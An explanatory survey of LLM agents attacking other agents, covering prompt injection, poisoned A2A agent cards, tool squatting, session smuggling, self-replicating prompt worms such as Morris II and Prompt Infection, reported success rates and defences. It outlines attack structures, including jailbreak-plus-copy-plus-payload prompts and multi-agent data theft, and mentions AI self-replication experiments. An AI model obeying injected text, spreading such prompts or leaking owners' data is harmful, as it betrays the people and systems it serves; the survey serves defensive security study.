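# Malicious agents that attack other agents: malware, phishing and harmful code in LLM multi-agent systems

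## What an active malicious agent is

An active malicious agent is an AI agent that attacks other agents, either directly or by sending them infected files, deceptive messages or harmful code. The study of these agents is a young branch of computer security that exists because companies and individuals now let AI agents work together with little supervision.

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, decides what to do next. The model acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a shell, which runs commands on a computer. Several agents that exchange messages, files or tasks form a multi-agent system, even if they have different owners.

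Suppose, for example, that a company keeps the code for its online shop in a repository, a shared store of files that records every change, and someone asks for a new payment page. An orchestrator agent splits up the job. A coding agent writes the page, a testing agent writes and runs the tests, and a reviewing agent reads the result and approves it. The testing agent's only information about what the coding agent did comes from the files in the repository and any note the coding agent left there. It has to trust most of this, because checking everything would mean redoing the coding agent's work.

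Most attacks on such a team exploit a weakness called prompt injection. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks where the instructions end and the material begins. An attacker can therefore place text in the agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the owner. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the underlying failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse". In the shop example, the attacker's text could be in a bug report, a software library's documentation or a comment in a code file. When the tester opens the file to see what needs testing, the text enters the model's input, and the model may then issue the attacker's command.

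This is harder to fix in teams of agents. A lone assistant could in principle treat everything it finds on the web only as information, but the tester can't treat the orchestrator's notes that way because its job is to follow them. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of an attack that spreads from agent to agent, lists "flat context trust" among the weaknesses common to agent frameworks, meaning that everything in the model's input gets much the same trust, wherever it came from.

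### Listening and attacking

The term "active" comes from *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes two modes of malicious behaviour. In passive listening mode, a malicious agent receives the information other agents share for the task and deliberately leaks the confidential parts to an attacker. In active communication mode, it spreads virus-infected files, other malicious code or phishing messages (messages that trick the recipient into doing something harmful) to attack or disrupt the agents around it.

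In practice, an active agent can do more damage than one that only listens. A listening agent can leak only the information that reaches it. A tester that gets a harmful command into the coder's shell can use everything the coder has access to, and if the coder then starts attacking too, more agents can be compromised. One agent can do both, and listening first would help it choose which agents to attack.

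He and colleagues asserted this danger but reported no experiment on it. They covered the two modes in a couple of sentences in a discussion of future trends, and suggested just as briefly that users authorise each step and that a separate "oracle" agent check sensitive tasks. The survey's case studies are illustrative scenes in a pixelated town whose residents are LLM agents. In one scene, an attacker recommends a fast third-party tool to an office worker, and the tool leaks the firm's client list. The scene is a plausible account of how an attack could run, but it isn't evidence of how often a real agent would accept the tool. In a later survey, which draws mainly on work from 2022 to 2025, Xu and colleagues judged the earlier survey's treatment of threats superficial and still rated research on interaction risks among agents as largely exploratory.

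Malware that uses a language model to attack ordinary computers falls outside the definition. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) that used a language model to work out a new attack for each computer it met. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported AI systems that could copy themselves unaided. In these experiments the language model directs the attack or the copying, and the target is a machine, not another LLM agent that goes wrong because of what it reads.

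### Where such an agent comes from

He and colleagues describe the two modes without specifying how the agent became malicious. The answer determines who is to blame and where to look for the cause.

An agent may be malicious from the start because an attacker built it, configured it or inserted it into the system. Planting such an agent is easiest where agents have different owners, for example on a marketplace where one firm's purchasing agent deals with unfamiliar sales agents from other firms. A planted agent can be malicious while working exactly as intended, because it follows the instructions of the attacker who owns it.

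An infected agent starts out benign, but harmful content it reads takes over its behaviour and makes it pass the content on. The attack in *AgentWorm* is of this type, and it spread from agent to agent over several hops. The infected agent's owner is also a victim. Neither the owner nor the agents that work with it have any particular reason to stop trusting it, so those agents keep accepting its files.

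An agent can also attack with no attacker behind it. If two agents have tasks that cannot both succeed, say because each must keep its own program running on a machine with room for one, then disabling the other agent becomes a way to complete the task. In the other cases, a person starts the attack. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, an AFP interview, Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, stressed that a human launches even a worm that afterwards replicates by itself. Planted and infected agents also depend on a person, since somebody had to write the harmful instruction. With agents in conflict, an investigator could search the configuration and everything the agents had read and find two ordinary but incompatible assignments, with no harmful instruction.

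An agent can also relay harm unknowingly. Suppose the coder copies a useful function from a public website into the repository, and the function contains a back door, a hidden way in for an attacker. The coder followed no injected instruction and did exactly what it would have done with a clean function. He et al. sketch a milder case in which an attacker corrupts the knowledge of a museum guide agent, and a school's teaching agent repeats the guide's false claims about fossils in its lessons.

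The coder in this example is a borderline case of a malicious agent. It sends harmful content to other agents, but it isn't acting on a hostile instruction or goal. A workable test is whether the content changed what the agent does. If the agent now behaves differently, it is infected; if it passed the content on in the course of its normal work, it is a relay. Applying the test requires access to the agent's records, because in both cases the recipient gets the same file from the same trusted agent.

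### How files, messages and code act on an agent

One agent can harm another through a file or package, a message or link, or a piece of code. These work differently on an agent than on a person at a computer.

Ordinary malware is a program, so it does nothing until a computer runs it. According to a Gizmodo article on the Toronto worm, a worm gets in by itself through security flaws, whereas a traditional virus needs a person to do something like open an infected file. An agent with a shell can take that person's place. Coding agents routinely install packages, often with nobody watching. If an agent installs an infected package, the program can run with the agent's permissions, and its payload, the part that does the damage, can copy out passwords or delete files. The text in the package doesn't have to fool the model, as long as the model installs the package.

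Text, unlike a conventional program, can affect an agent merely by being read. A file of English sentences contains no program for a virus scanner to find, and it might only puzzle a person who read it. But an agent may treat the same sentences as an instruction and use its tools to carry it out. Models ignore or refuse many injected instructions. These instructions are also less predictable than conventional programs, which usually do the same thing each time they run under the same conditions. An injected instruction can work on one model and fail on another, or fail on the same model on a second try.

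Messages and links show most clearly how phishing an agent differs from phishing a person. Phishing a person relies on a false belief, such as when a victim types in a password because they think the email comes from their bank. An agent can be phished without any belief about the sender, because it can be enough that the message is in the form of a task and the model tends to carry out tasks. Links also require fewer steps to work on an agent. A person who follows a phishing link usually has to do something else, such as fill in a form, before any harm results. When an agent loads the page, the text goes into the model's input, along with any instruction somebody put there.

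This contrast can be overstated, because an agent can also act on a plain falsehood, such as a claim that the orchestrator has already approved a change, much as an office clerk might. Xu and colleagues treat social engineering between agents (manipulation by deceit) as a separate threat and trace it to mechanisms other than instruction boundary collapse. A defence that perfectly separated instructions from data would still leave an agent vulnerable to lies.

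Code handed over as finished work is often the slowest carrier. The coder delivers a function and the reviewer approves it, but nothing happens until somebody runs the program. The tester might run it a minute later, or the shop's own server might run it after the launch, in which case it may harm the shop's customers and none of the agents. Code files can also contain comments, which the computer skips when it runs the program but a language model reads along with everything else. A single file can therefore hold both a harmful program for the machine and an injected instruction for the agent.

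### Attack success rate

An injected instruction works only some of the time, so researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attack met the study's criterion for success. Each study sets its own criterion, so percentages from different studies often aren't comparable.

When an attacker injects a message addressed to the tester, a study might count the attack as successful if the tester attempts the command in the message, if the command runs, if the payload does its damage, or if the tester also forwards the message to the coder. Counting attempts will give a higher success rate than counting completed damage in the same trials. Studies can also differ in whether they count a run in which the model refused as a failure or exclude it from the total.

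The Toronto worm attacked computers, not agents, but it shows how widely reported success rates can vary within one experiment. Guan and colleagues ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The preprint gives these results as 73.8% and 61.8% of the network. The second figure is 20.4 divided by 33, but 23.1 divided by 33 is 70.0%. The published 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified, so the two percentages, given in the same sentence, seem to have different denominators. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that 44% of individual exploitation attempts succeeded.

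The 44% success rate per attempt is compatible with the other numbers because the worm could try again. If attempts were independent (which they won't quite be), at least one of three would succeed about 82% of the time. Success is less likely when a message has to pass through a chain of agents. On the same assumption, a message that hijacks 60% of the agents it reaches would get through three in a row only about 22% of the time. A report of an attack may give the success rate per attempt, per target or per chain, which are different quantities.

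An attack's success rate can also depend on what is counted. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes an Anthropic test in which a large model tried to spread a smaller one across eight networked machines. The smaller model reached all eight machines in four of the five trials and seven in the other. The success rate was therefore 80% counted by trial and 97.5% counted by machine.

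For attacks on agents themselves, *AgentWorm* reports a success rate of 63%, pooled over five language models, three routes of infection and three payloads. This shows that the attack often works, but an owner can't tell from the pooled figure how much risk one agent running a particular model faces.

Rates also go out of date quickly. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether a model could break into a vulnerable machine and start a working copy of a language model there. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and its successor Opus 4.6 in 81%, although Opus 4.6 copied the freely available Qwen model, not itself. These percentages measure the attacker's skill, which should rise as models improve. In a prompt-injection experiment, the rate depends heavily on whether the victim complies, so a newer victim model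 could lower or raise it. The newer model may be better at recognising an injected instruction, but it is probably also better at carrying one out.

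## How one agent can reach and harm another

A malicious agent can harm other agents only through something it shares with them. In the online-shop team, the coder, the tester and the reviewer exchange messages and work in the same repository. They may also share a memory, a catalogue of tools or a computer.

### Routes inside one team

The simplest way for one agent to reach another is to send it a message. A malicious coder agent can send the tester agent a request, a link or a false report, and the software around the tester's model adds it to the model's input. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a component that would decide whether an agent should accept an incoming message, and reports that most existing frameworks let agents act on messages without this check. The software often knows which agent sent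 a message but rarely checks whether that agent has a legitimate reason to make the request. For example, a coder may reasonably tell a tester which function has changed, but it has no obvious reason to tell the tester to install a program.

Cutting the link between two agents doesn't necessarily stop one from reaching the other. If the coder can report only to the orchestrator, it can still claim in its report that the tests need a certain package. The orchestrator may then tell the tester to install it, and the tester is supposed to obey the orchestrator.

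An agent can also put harmful content in a shared file. A repository records who made each change, but an agent that opens the file, perhaps weeks later, usually sees only the contents and not who wrote them. Code adds a further risk because testing it means running it. If the reviewer reads the new payment page only after the tests pass, the tester has already run any harmful code the coder put there.

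In some systems the agents also save notes and past results in a shared memory. MetaGPT, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company, has a shared pool of messages. A false entry in such a pool can reach every agent that looks up the subject, even in jobs that start after the malicious agent has gone. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker gets another agent to store a malicious website as the user's favourite shop, which influences the agent's later actions. To catch this, the system would have to record who made each entry and on what grounds, and show that to the agent reading it.

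An attacker can influence an agent for longer through its configuration files, because the agent's software loads them into the model's instructions at every start. These files often sit in the project folder, where other agents can edit them. If a malicious coder adds a line to the tester's file, that line will appear among the owner's instructions the next time the tester starts, and restarting the tester won't remove it. The AgentWorm attack took over such files. The agent's software lacks a check at each start that the files match the versions the owner last approved.

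Agents can also install skills or connect to tools that somebody else runs. They reach many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A malicious agent that can publish to a registry, the catalogue from which agents pick tools, can register a tool under a misleading name or description. This is called tool squatting, and it works because a model typically chooses a tool by its description without inspecting the program behind it. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists several variants, such as giving a tool nearly the same name as a trusted one or changing what a tool does after users start to rely on it. A registry that vets a tool only once will miss the later change.

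An agent can attack another on the same machine without going through its model. If both run under the same user account, the operating system treats them as one user, so a malicious coding agent may be able to read a testing agent's passwords, replace its files or stop its program. Recognising every injected instruction would not protect the testing agent from this. Shared email and cloud accounts have a similar weakness, and their logs may not show which agent acted. The usual remedy is to isolate agents with separate accounts and sandboxes.

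### One stream of text

Most of the other routes depend on the weakness behind prompt injection, which is that a model reads its owner's instructions, tool output and other agents' messages in one stream. The software around the model puts markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the owner's part more weight, but this learned tendency can fail. Unlike an operating system, which can block a user without permission from opening a file, a marker can't prevent the text that follows it from influencing the model.

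*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent's resistance to hidden instructions depends heavily on how its owner's instructions are worded. The researchers asked a simple agent to summarise a web page that contained an invisible instruction, and ran each version of the test 50 times. With no safeguard, the agent followed hidden instructions to change its behaviour in 90% of runs and to take on a new identity in 98%. Telling the agent what it must not do made little difference (100% and 94%). When the researchers also told it how to respond, the rates fell to 4% and 0%. With a general warning to expect attacks, both rates were 64%.

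The same researchers gave an agent a secret code and told it not to reveal it. Asking for the code directly failed, but asking the agent to repeat its last prompt worked. The software had placed the owner's instructions just before the user's question, so the model repeated them as its last prompt, including the code. A filter that blocked the code stopped this until the researchers asked for the digits in a different format.

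The origin of text becomes even harder to trace as the text moves between agents. Ordinary software can label a piece of data and keep the label attached through every operation. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method fails with language models, because a model blends all its inputs as it processes them and no label survives. If the coder reads a poisoned bug report and summarises it for the tester, the tester receives the coder's own words. The surrounding software can still record that the coder read an untrusted file, but to be safe it would then have to distrust everything the coder wrote afterwards.

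### How a task travels over A2A

Agents that share an owner can use any message format the owner chooses, but agents with different owners need a common standard. One widely supported standard is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation that June. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol, and its version 1.0 dates from March 2026.

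Suppose the shop's orchestrator needs delivery quotes from a courier company's agent. The courier first publishes an agent card, a structured text file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's name, description and skills, the address for sending it work and how to log in. The orchestrator may look for the card at that address, find it in a registry or get it from its own settings. *Agent Discovery*, part of the A2A Project's protocol documentation, notes that A2A defines no standard interface for registries, so each one can set its own rules about who gets in.

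The orchestrator's software then puts the card's text into the model's input, and the model decides whether the courier suits the job. A2A does not give skills a fixed meaning. As Ghumare explains in the second part of the guide, a skill is a set of names, tags and examples, so the owner must still rely on a model or write rules to match a job to an agent.

Once the orchestrator has chosen, it logs in and sends a message. The courier's agent can answer at once or open a task, which has an identifier and passes through states such as "submitted" and "working". The agent can also pause the task to ask for more information or authorisation. The task ends when the agent completes, fails, cancels or rejects it, and a completed task normally returns a result, such as the list of quotes. The courier's agent is opaque to the orchestrator, which sees the card, the messages and the task's state but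 not the other agent's model, tools or memory.

### Misleading agent cards

An attacker's card can affect the orchestrator before the attacker's agent receives any work. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) sorts the possible manipulations into ten kinds. Some steer the choice of agent through hidden instructions, inflated claims or text aimed at an automated checker. Others misrepresent what the agent can do, for instance by listing several skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The rest help a card get past inspection, for example with lookalike characters or a lot of padding.

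Security companies have built such attacks on test systems. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent card containing instructions that the host's model can mistake for its own. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes a card written so that the host would pick the rogue agent for every task and send it all the user's sensitive data. The rogue agent could also return false results, which the host or the user would then act on.

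Real cards of this kind seem to be rare so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid cards, of which two annotators judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The advertising copy in one live card included a claim that its agent, Einstein, should be the top recommendation among cryptocurrency agents and blockchain analytics tools, which is closer to gaming a search engine than to malware. But the annotators judged only the text of the cards, so a harmless-looking card for an agent that steals data would have counted as benign. The survey would also have missed agents on private networks.

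A card can carry a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. The signature doesn't show that the card's claims are true, and A2A has no step for testing a claimed skill. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this without breaking any of the protocol's rules. The attacker's agent advertises a skill it lacks, receives a task with confidential data, copies the data and returns an invented result.

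Qiao and colleagues measured how easily the wording of a card sways the choice. They copied the card of an agent that books plane tickets, changed one part of the copy, and asked GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model to pick an agent for 106 booking requests. When the copy's description repeated the original text three times, the models chose it 89.6% of the time on average. They chose the orchestrator the rest of the time and never picked the unaltered card. But when one name was longer, the models chose the shorter one 96.7% of the time. With two descriptions of similar length, one positive in tone and one negative, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time, and 84% when the two were closer in tone.

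An attacker may therefore be able to win tasks with flattering text alone, without a hidden instruction. The study didn't measure any later harm, because each trial ended when the model picked an agent. None of the trials offered two identical cards, so some of the preference might have come from something else, such as the order of the list. The paper appeared in October 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may choose differently.

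### Injected requests and smuggled instructions

Qiao and colleagues also tested whether an injected request could pass through one agent to another over A2A. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. A root agent delegated work to an agent that held a secret key and, in a later version of the test, to one that could read files. The researchers typed the attacker's requests to the root agent themselves, so no agent in the test was malicious.

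A single request for the key failed in all five runs, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five. The file agent had been told not to open sensitive files, but it opened a private settings file in two of five runs when the researchers simply asked, and in all five when they also falsely said the file was harmless. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that the lie mattered. If it made no difference, all three refusals would still fall among the plain requests by chance about one time in twelve.

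There was little sign of harm spreading from agent to agent. In a group chat of three agents and a channel for human input, one agent revealed its secret in one case, and the other two didn't repeat it.

In a demonstration Unit 42 published in October 2025, a malicious research assistant attacked a financial assistant that could see a user's portfolio and buy shares. The financial assistant sent the research assistant, a remote agent, a request for market news over A2A. A2A lets two agents exchange several messages within one session, and the research assistant used this to slip extra requests between the original question and its answer. Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling.

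In one run, the research assistant asked harmless-looking clarification questions, and the financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the research assistant's extra requests led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. Both times the research assistant also delivered the news summary. The developers' interface showed the exchange, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the final answer.

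Unlike a poisoned document, whose text is fixed, a malicious agent can read each reply and adjust its next message. Unit 42 showed that the attack is possible but reported no success rate. For the share purchase, it assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the victim had. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks, said it had not seen the technique used in practice.

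### When agents have different owners

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems by how much common governance the agents have. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree on rules for a shared platform, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The further a system is from having a single owner, the fewer of the necessary controls any one organisation can apply by itself.

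If the shop's own coder turns malicious, the shop can stop it, read its records and change its permissions, but it can't do any of this to the courier's agent. The two companies may also lack a common authority that vouches for identities, which, as Ko and colleagues point out, makes it easier for one agent to impersonate another.

The shop also cannot see what happens on the courier's side. If an attacker takes over the courier's agent, its card, address and login can stay the same, and its first false quote will look like any other quote. Each company keeps its own logs, and Ko and colleagues note that legal and privacy rules forbid sharing them in full. So an investigator at the shop could see that the orchestrator acted on a bad message but not find out why the courier's agent sent it.

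Responsibility becomes harder to trace when tasks pass through several companies. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to arrange a delivery abroad, and the shop's agent passes the job to a courier's agent, which passes part of it to a customs agent. If the customs agent needs a login for another service, its request travels back up the chain to the customer. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A attaches no record of who first asked, so the request seems to come from the shop. A malicious courier agent could keep and reuse any credentials that pass through it. Ghumare notes that credentials should travel by a separate channel for this reason, but whoever issues them still can't tell from the protocol which agent requested them or on whose behalf.

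Two clients of the same remote agent can also affect each other without knowing it, through what the agent remembers. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, and the remote agent may remember everything said within that context. Lotfi and colleagues found no rule that ties a context to the client that started it. A client that learned another client's context identifier could add its own messages, receive answers based on the other client's private data, and leave false information for the next task.

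These attacks are two of 11 weaknesses that Lotfi and colleagues derived from the text of the A2A specification. They used a language model to turn the specification into a map of permitted steps and to search that map for attacks that break no rule. A manual expert review upheld 11 of the 15 distinct candidates. Lotfi and colleagues haven't yet reproduced the attacks on running agents, and a company could add the missing checks to its own server.

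Unit 42 maintains that session smuggling reveals no flaw in A2A itself, because any protocol that keeps track of a conversation would allow it between agents that trust each other. The owner of each agent must therefore decide how far to trust the others. Lotfi and colleagues, by contrast, treat the absence of a necessary rule as a flaw in the protocol. Some of the gaps they found need a change to the standard, because a record of who asked for what is of little use unless every company in the chain passes it on.

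The table lists the routes with the check that is usually missing from each.

| Route | Carrier | Effect on the victim | Missing check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct message | Message or link | Follows a request or believes a false report | Whether the sender may ask for this |
| Shared files and repositories | File, package or code | Runs harmful code or follows text in a file | Review before the first run or reading |
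| Shared memory | Stored message | Relies on a false entry in later tasks | Who wrote the entry, and on what grounds |
| Configuration file | File | Treats the attacker's text as its owner's at every start | Comparison with the approved version |
| Skills and tool registries | Package or tool description | Chooses and uses a harmful tool | Whether the tool matches its description, now and after updates |
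| A2A between different owners | Agent card or message | Picks a rogue agent, leaks data or takes unwanted actions | Proof of claimed skills; a record of who asked for what |
| Shared machine or account | None needed, or code | Loses passwords, files or its running program | Separate accounts and permissions |

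## Phishing messages that copy themselves from agent to agent

A phishing message sent to one agent normally affects only that agent. It can spread if it also tells the agent to copy the whole text into whatever it sends next. This kind of injected instruction is a self-replicating prompt, and it can turn ordinary text into a worm. The second agent receives the copy from an agent it works with, follows it and sends it on to a third. The attacker doesn't need to run a program on anyone's computer, because each agent's own model copies the message.

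Three experiments have tested how well this works. The first two date from 2024, so their success rates describe models that are now old.

### Morris II

In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented a worm that targets email assistants that use language models (*Here Comes The AI Worm*). They called it Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

The paper defined a self-replicating prompt by its effect on the model. Let G be the model and x the prompt, with any other text w before it and y after it. The prompt is self-replicating if G(w, x, y) contains both the payload and x. The next model to read that output therefore receives the same prompt. In the paper's revised version, the prompt has three parts: a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its rules), an instruction to copy the prompt, and an instruction to do something harmful.

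Cohen and colleagues showed two ways for the prompt to spread. One targets assistants that use the model's output to decide what to do with an email. A prompt hidden in an attached image gets the assistant to forward the message as soon as it arrives, which spreads the worm.

The other way is slower and uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The assistant stores each email with an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents what the text is about. When the user wants a draft, the assistant computes an embedding for the new message, compares it with the stored ones, and gives the model the emails with the closest matches as background.

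Say an attacker emails Dana, who uses such an assistant, and the assistant stores the email. A week later, Ben writes to Dana about something related, and she asks for a draft reply. The assistant retrieves the attacker's email along with other old messages, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. The draft answers Ben normally, but below the answer it lists private details from Dana's other emails and repeats the attacker's prompt. If Dana sends the draft, Ben's assistant stores it, and the same thing can happen when Ben next asks for a draft.

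The private details go to Ben and never reach the attacker, because the prompt influences only what the model writes and the email program decides where the message goes. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the purpose of such a leak as embarrassing the users. A phishing link, however, lets the attacker profit from anyone who follows it.

### How far the emails spread

For the January 2025 revision, Cohen and colleagues built an assistant around Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model. They gave it 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose staff emails are a standard research collection. They put the poisoned email into each mailbox themselves and had the assistant write 3,000 drafts.

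With 20 old emails as background, the attack worked in about 20% of cases when the assistant replied to an email or expanded a draft. An attack counted as successful if the assistant retrieved the poisoned email, copied its instructions word for word and leaked at least one private item. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote an email from only a subject line. The poisoned email opened with a paragraph about Enron, which the subject lines didn't mention.

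Cohen and colleagues concluded that the worm would reach a new user about once every five emails. But the assistant retrieved 20 emails for each draft, a fifth of the mailbox, so it would also have retrieved a randomly chosen email about 20% of the time. Much of the attack's success may therefore have come from the small size of the mailboxes. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, 20 would be 0.2% of the total. In another test, the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox for each draft. It retrieved the email with the Enron paragraph 77.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 70% expected by chance, and a version that opened with a greeting just 19.5% of the time.

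The assistant copied the malicious prompt more reliably than it retrieved the email containing it. Cohen and colleagues simulated chains of 20 employees, each sending the next an email written by the assistant. They placed the poisoned email in the model's input at every step, so the assistant never had to retrieve it. The model both copied the prompt and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th step. After that, the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. In a comparison of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had dropped to 64% by the 20th step.

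Some of the stolen data was false. When the prompt asked only for email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output appeared nowhere in the emails the model had read if it had read ten, and 37% if it had read 100. The model often made up a full address from a name it had seen in an old thread.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the conference version of the study, reported a much faster spread, in which each infected user's assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one success in five emails, that would take about 100 emails per infected user, and the 20 successful emails would have to reach different people with vulnerable assistants.

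### A filter for copied text

A worm of this kind has to reproduce its own text, so Cohen and colleagues built a filter, the Virtual Donkey, that compares each draft with the emails the model read before writing it. The filter calculates three standard measures of text overlap and passes the highest scores to a small classifier, which warns the user if the draft repeats too much. It needs no second language model, so it adds little computation or delay.

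In tests on Enron emails, the filter caught every infected draft and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of clean ones. But half the drafts in the test were infected. If only one draft in 10,000 were infected, the same filter would raise about 150 false alarms for every infected draft it caught, and users might well start to ignore the warnings.

The filter worked well on payloads and jailbreaks it hadn't seen in training, including a version that added a phishing link. It worked less well on Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as US Secretary of State. The chance that it scored a random infected draft as more suspicious than a random clean one was 99% or more on the Enron emails, but ranged from 79% to 97% on the Clinton emails, depending on the overlap measures used.

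Cohen and colleagues didn't test the filter against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could write a prompt that asks for a paraphrase, which would share less text with the original. It isn't clear how well a paraphrased prompt would survive a long chain, because the experiments counted only exact copies as successes.

They also discussed letting the assistant store only emails from known senders. This would keep out the attacker's first message but do much less against later copies, because those can come from people the recipient already knows, as Ben's comes from Dana.

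### Prompt Infection

Morris II spread between assistants that belonged to different people. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) studied a self-replicating prompt inside a single application, where several agents handle a user's request one after another. Usually only the first agent reads outside material such as emails, PDFs or web pages. That agent can copy the prompt into its report to the later agents, which exposes them to the attack even though they never see the attacker's document.

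The prompt has four parts. The first makes the agent abandon its original task. The second, the payload, gives each agent instructions based on its role and tools. The third is a shared note that collects data as the prompt moves between agents, so that an agent with access to secrets can pass them to one with internet access. The fourth makes each agent pass on the whole prompt.

To steal data, at least three agents must cooperate. A reader agent opens the infected document and passes the prompt to an agent that manages a database. The database agent adds customer records to the shared note. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the records to the attacker. Each agent does part of the theft with tools it legitimately has.

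In the other scenarios, the target is the person using the application. The final answer may contain an attempt to get the user's financial details (a scam), a malicious link (malware), or propaganda or false information (manipulated content). The last agent is told to leave out the copying instruction, so the user sees what looks like an ordinary answer.

Lee and Tiwari wrote 120 user requests involving emails, PDFs and web pages, and paired them with infected documents. The first agent read the document, and later agents worked as a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer. For data theft, the attack succeeded if the coding agent wrote the request to send the data out. For the other scenarios, it succeeded if the last agent produced the harmful content and kept the prompt hidden. No real users took part, so the malware results don't measure how many people would click the link.

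The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and two topologies. With global messaging, every agent saw the full message history. With local messaging, an agent saw only part of the history, from the agents before it. As a baseline, Lee and Tiwari used a prompt that made the first agent give the second an order but contained no instruction to keep copying.

With global messaging, copying raised the success rate in the scam, malware and manipulation scenarios by 13.92% over the baseline for GPT-4o and by 209% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But in data theft with more than three agents, the simpler prompt did better by 8.48% on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to copy a long prompt made agents more likely to make mistakes in an already complicated task.

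The self-replicating prompt succeeded about 20% less often with local messaging, because the attack ended if a single agent failed to pass the prompt on. The simpler prompt rarely got past the second agent. Limiting what each agent can see therefore reduced the attack's success but did not prevent it.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o is harder to interpret. Lee and Tiwari report that GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted infection better overall, but that GPT-4o was better at recognising attacks because it ignored 66% of the self-replicating ones, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These percentages come from a breakdown of why attacks failed. If few attacks on GPT-4o failed, it could have ignored most of those and still been easier to infect. The breakdown does support their claim that GPT-4o made fewer mistakes when it copied the prompt or carried out the harmful task, which suggests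 that a more capable model can also carry out an attack more reliably.

### LLM Tagging

Lee and Tiwari propose a defence called LLM Tagging, which adds a marker to each agent's responses so that the next agent can tell they came from another agent and not from the user. Without the marker, the next agent may give an infected report the same authority as a user's request.

Neither tagging nor existing defences against prompt injection stopped the attack on their own. Lee and Tiwari found that combining them gave robust protection and greatly reduced the spread.

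A tag is probably too weak alone because it shows where a message came from, but not whether the model should follow it. The model can't ignore all instructions from other agents, since some come from the orchestrator. The tag would also be accurate on an infected message, since a trusted agent did send it. Another defence has to identify which parts of the message the model shouldn't obey.

The results are from 2024 and cover one family of attacks. An attacker who knew about the tags could write a prompt that gives the agent a false reason to ignore them, such as that the user had asked it to relay the order.

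### Infection in a simulated town

Lee and Tiwari also tested the prompt in a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The researchers overrode the agents' original instructions directly instead of hiding the prompt in a document, so the test measured how an infection spreads but not how easily it starts.

The prompt reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, all 20 in the next after 6.3, and all 50 in the largest after just under 11. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so the prompt needs at least four turns to reach ten agents and six to reach 50. It took slightly longer than this minimum in the smallest town and nearly twice as long in the largest. The spread slowed towards the end, when infected agents mostly met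 others that were already infected.

Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were, and the model itself rated their importance. The prompt spread fast only when it also manipulated this rating. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents quickly fell to zero, apparently because agents that had heard the prompt didn't recall it often enough to pass it on.

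### Why the poisoned text often stays buried

The same problem affects any attack that waits in a mailbox or document collection. An injected instruction can't do anything until the software retrieves it, and many experiments skipped this step. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes tests in which the user asks about the latest email and that email is the poisoned one, and tests in which the collection contains only the malicious text. These tests show what happens after retrieval, but not whether an ordinary question would retrieve the text.

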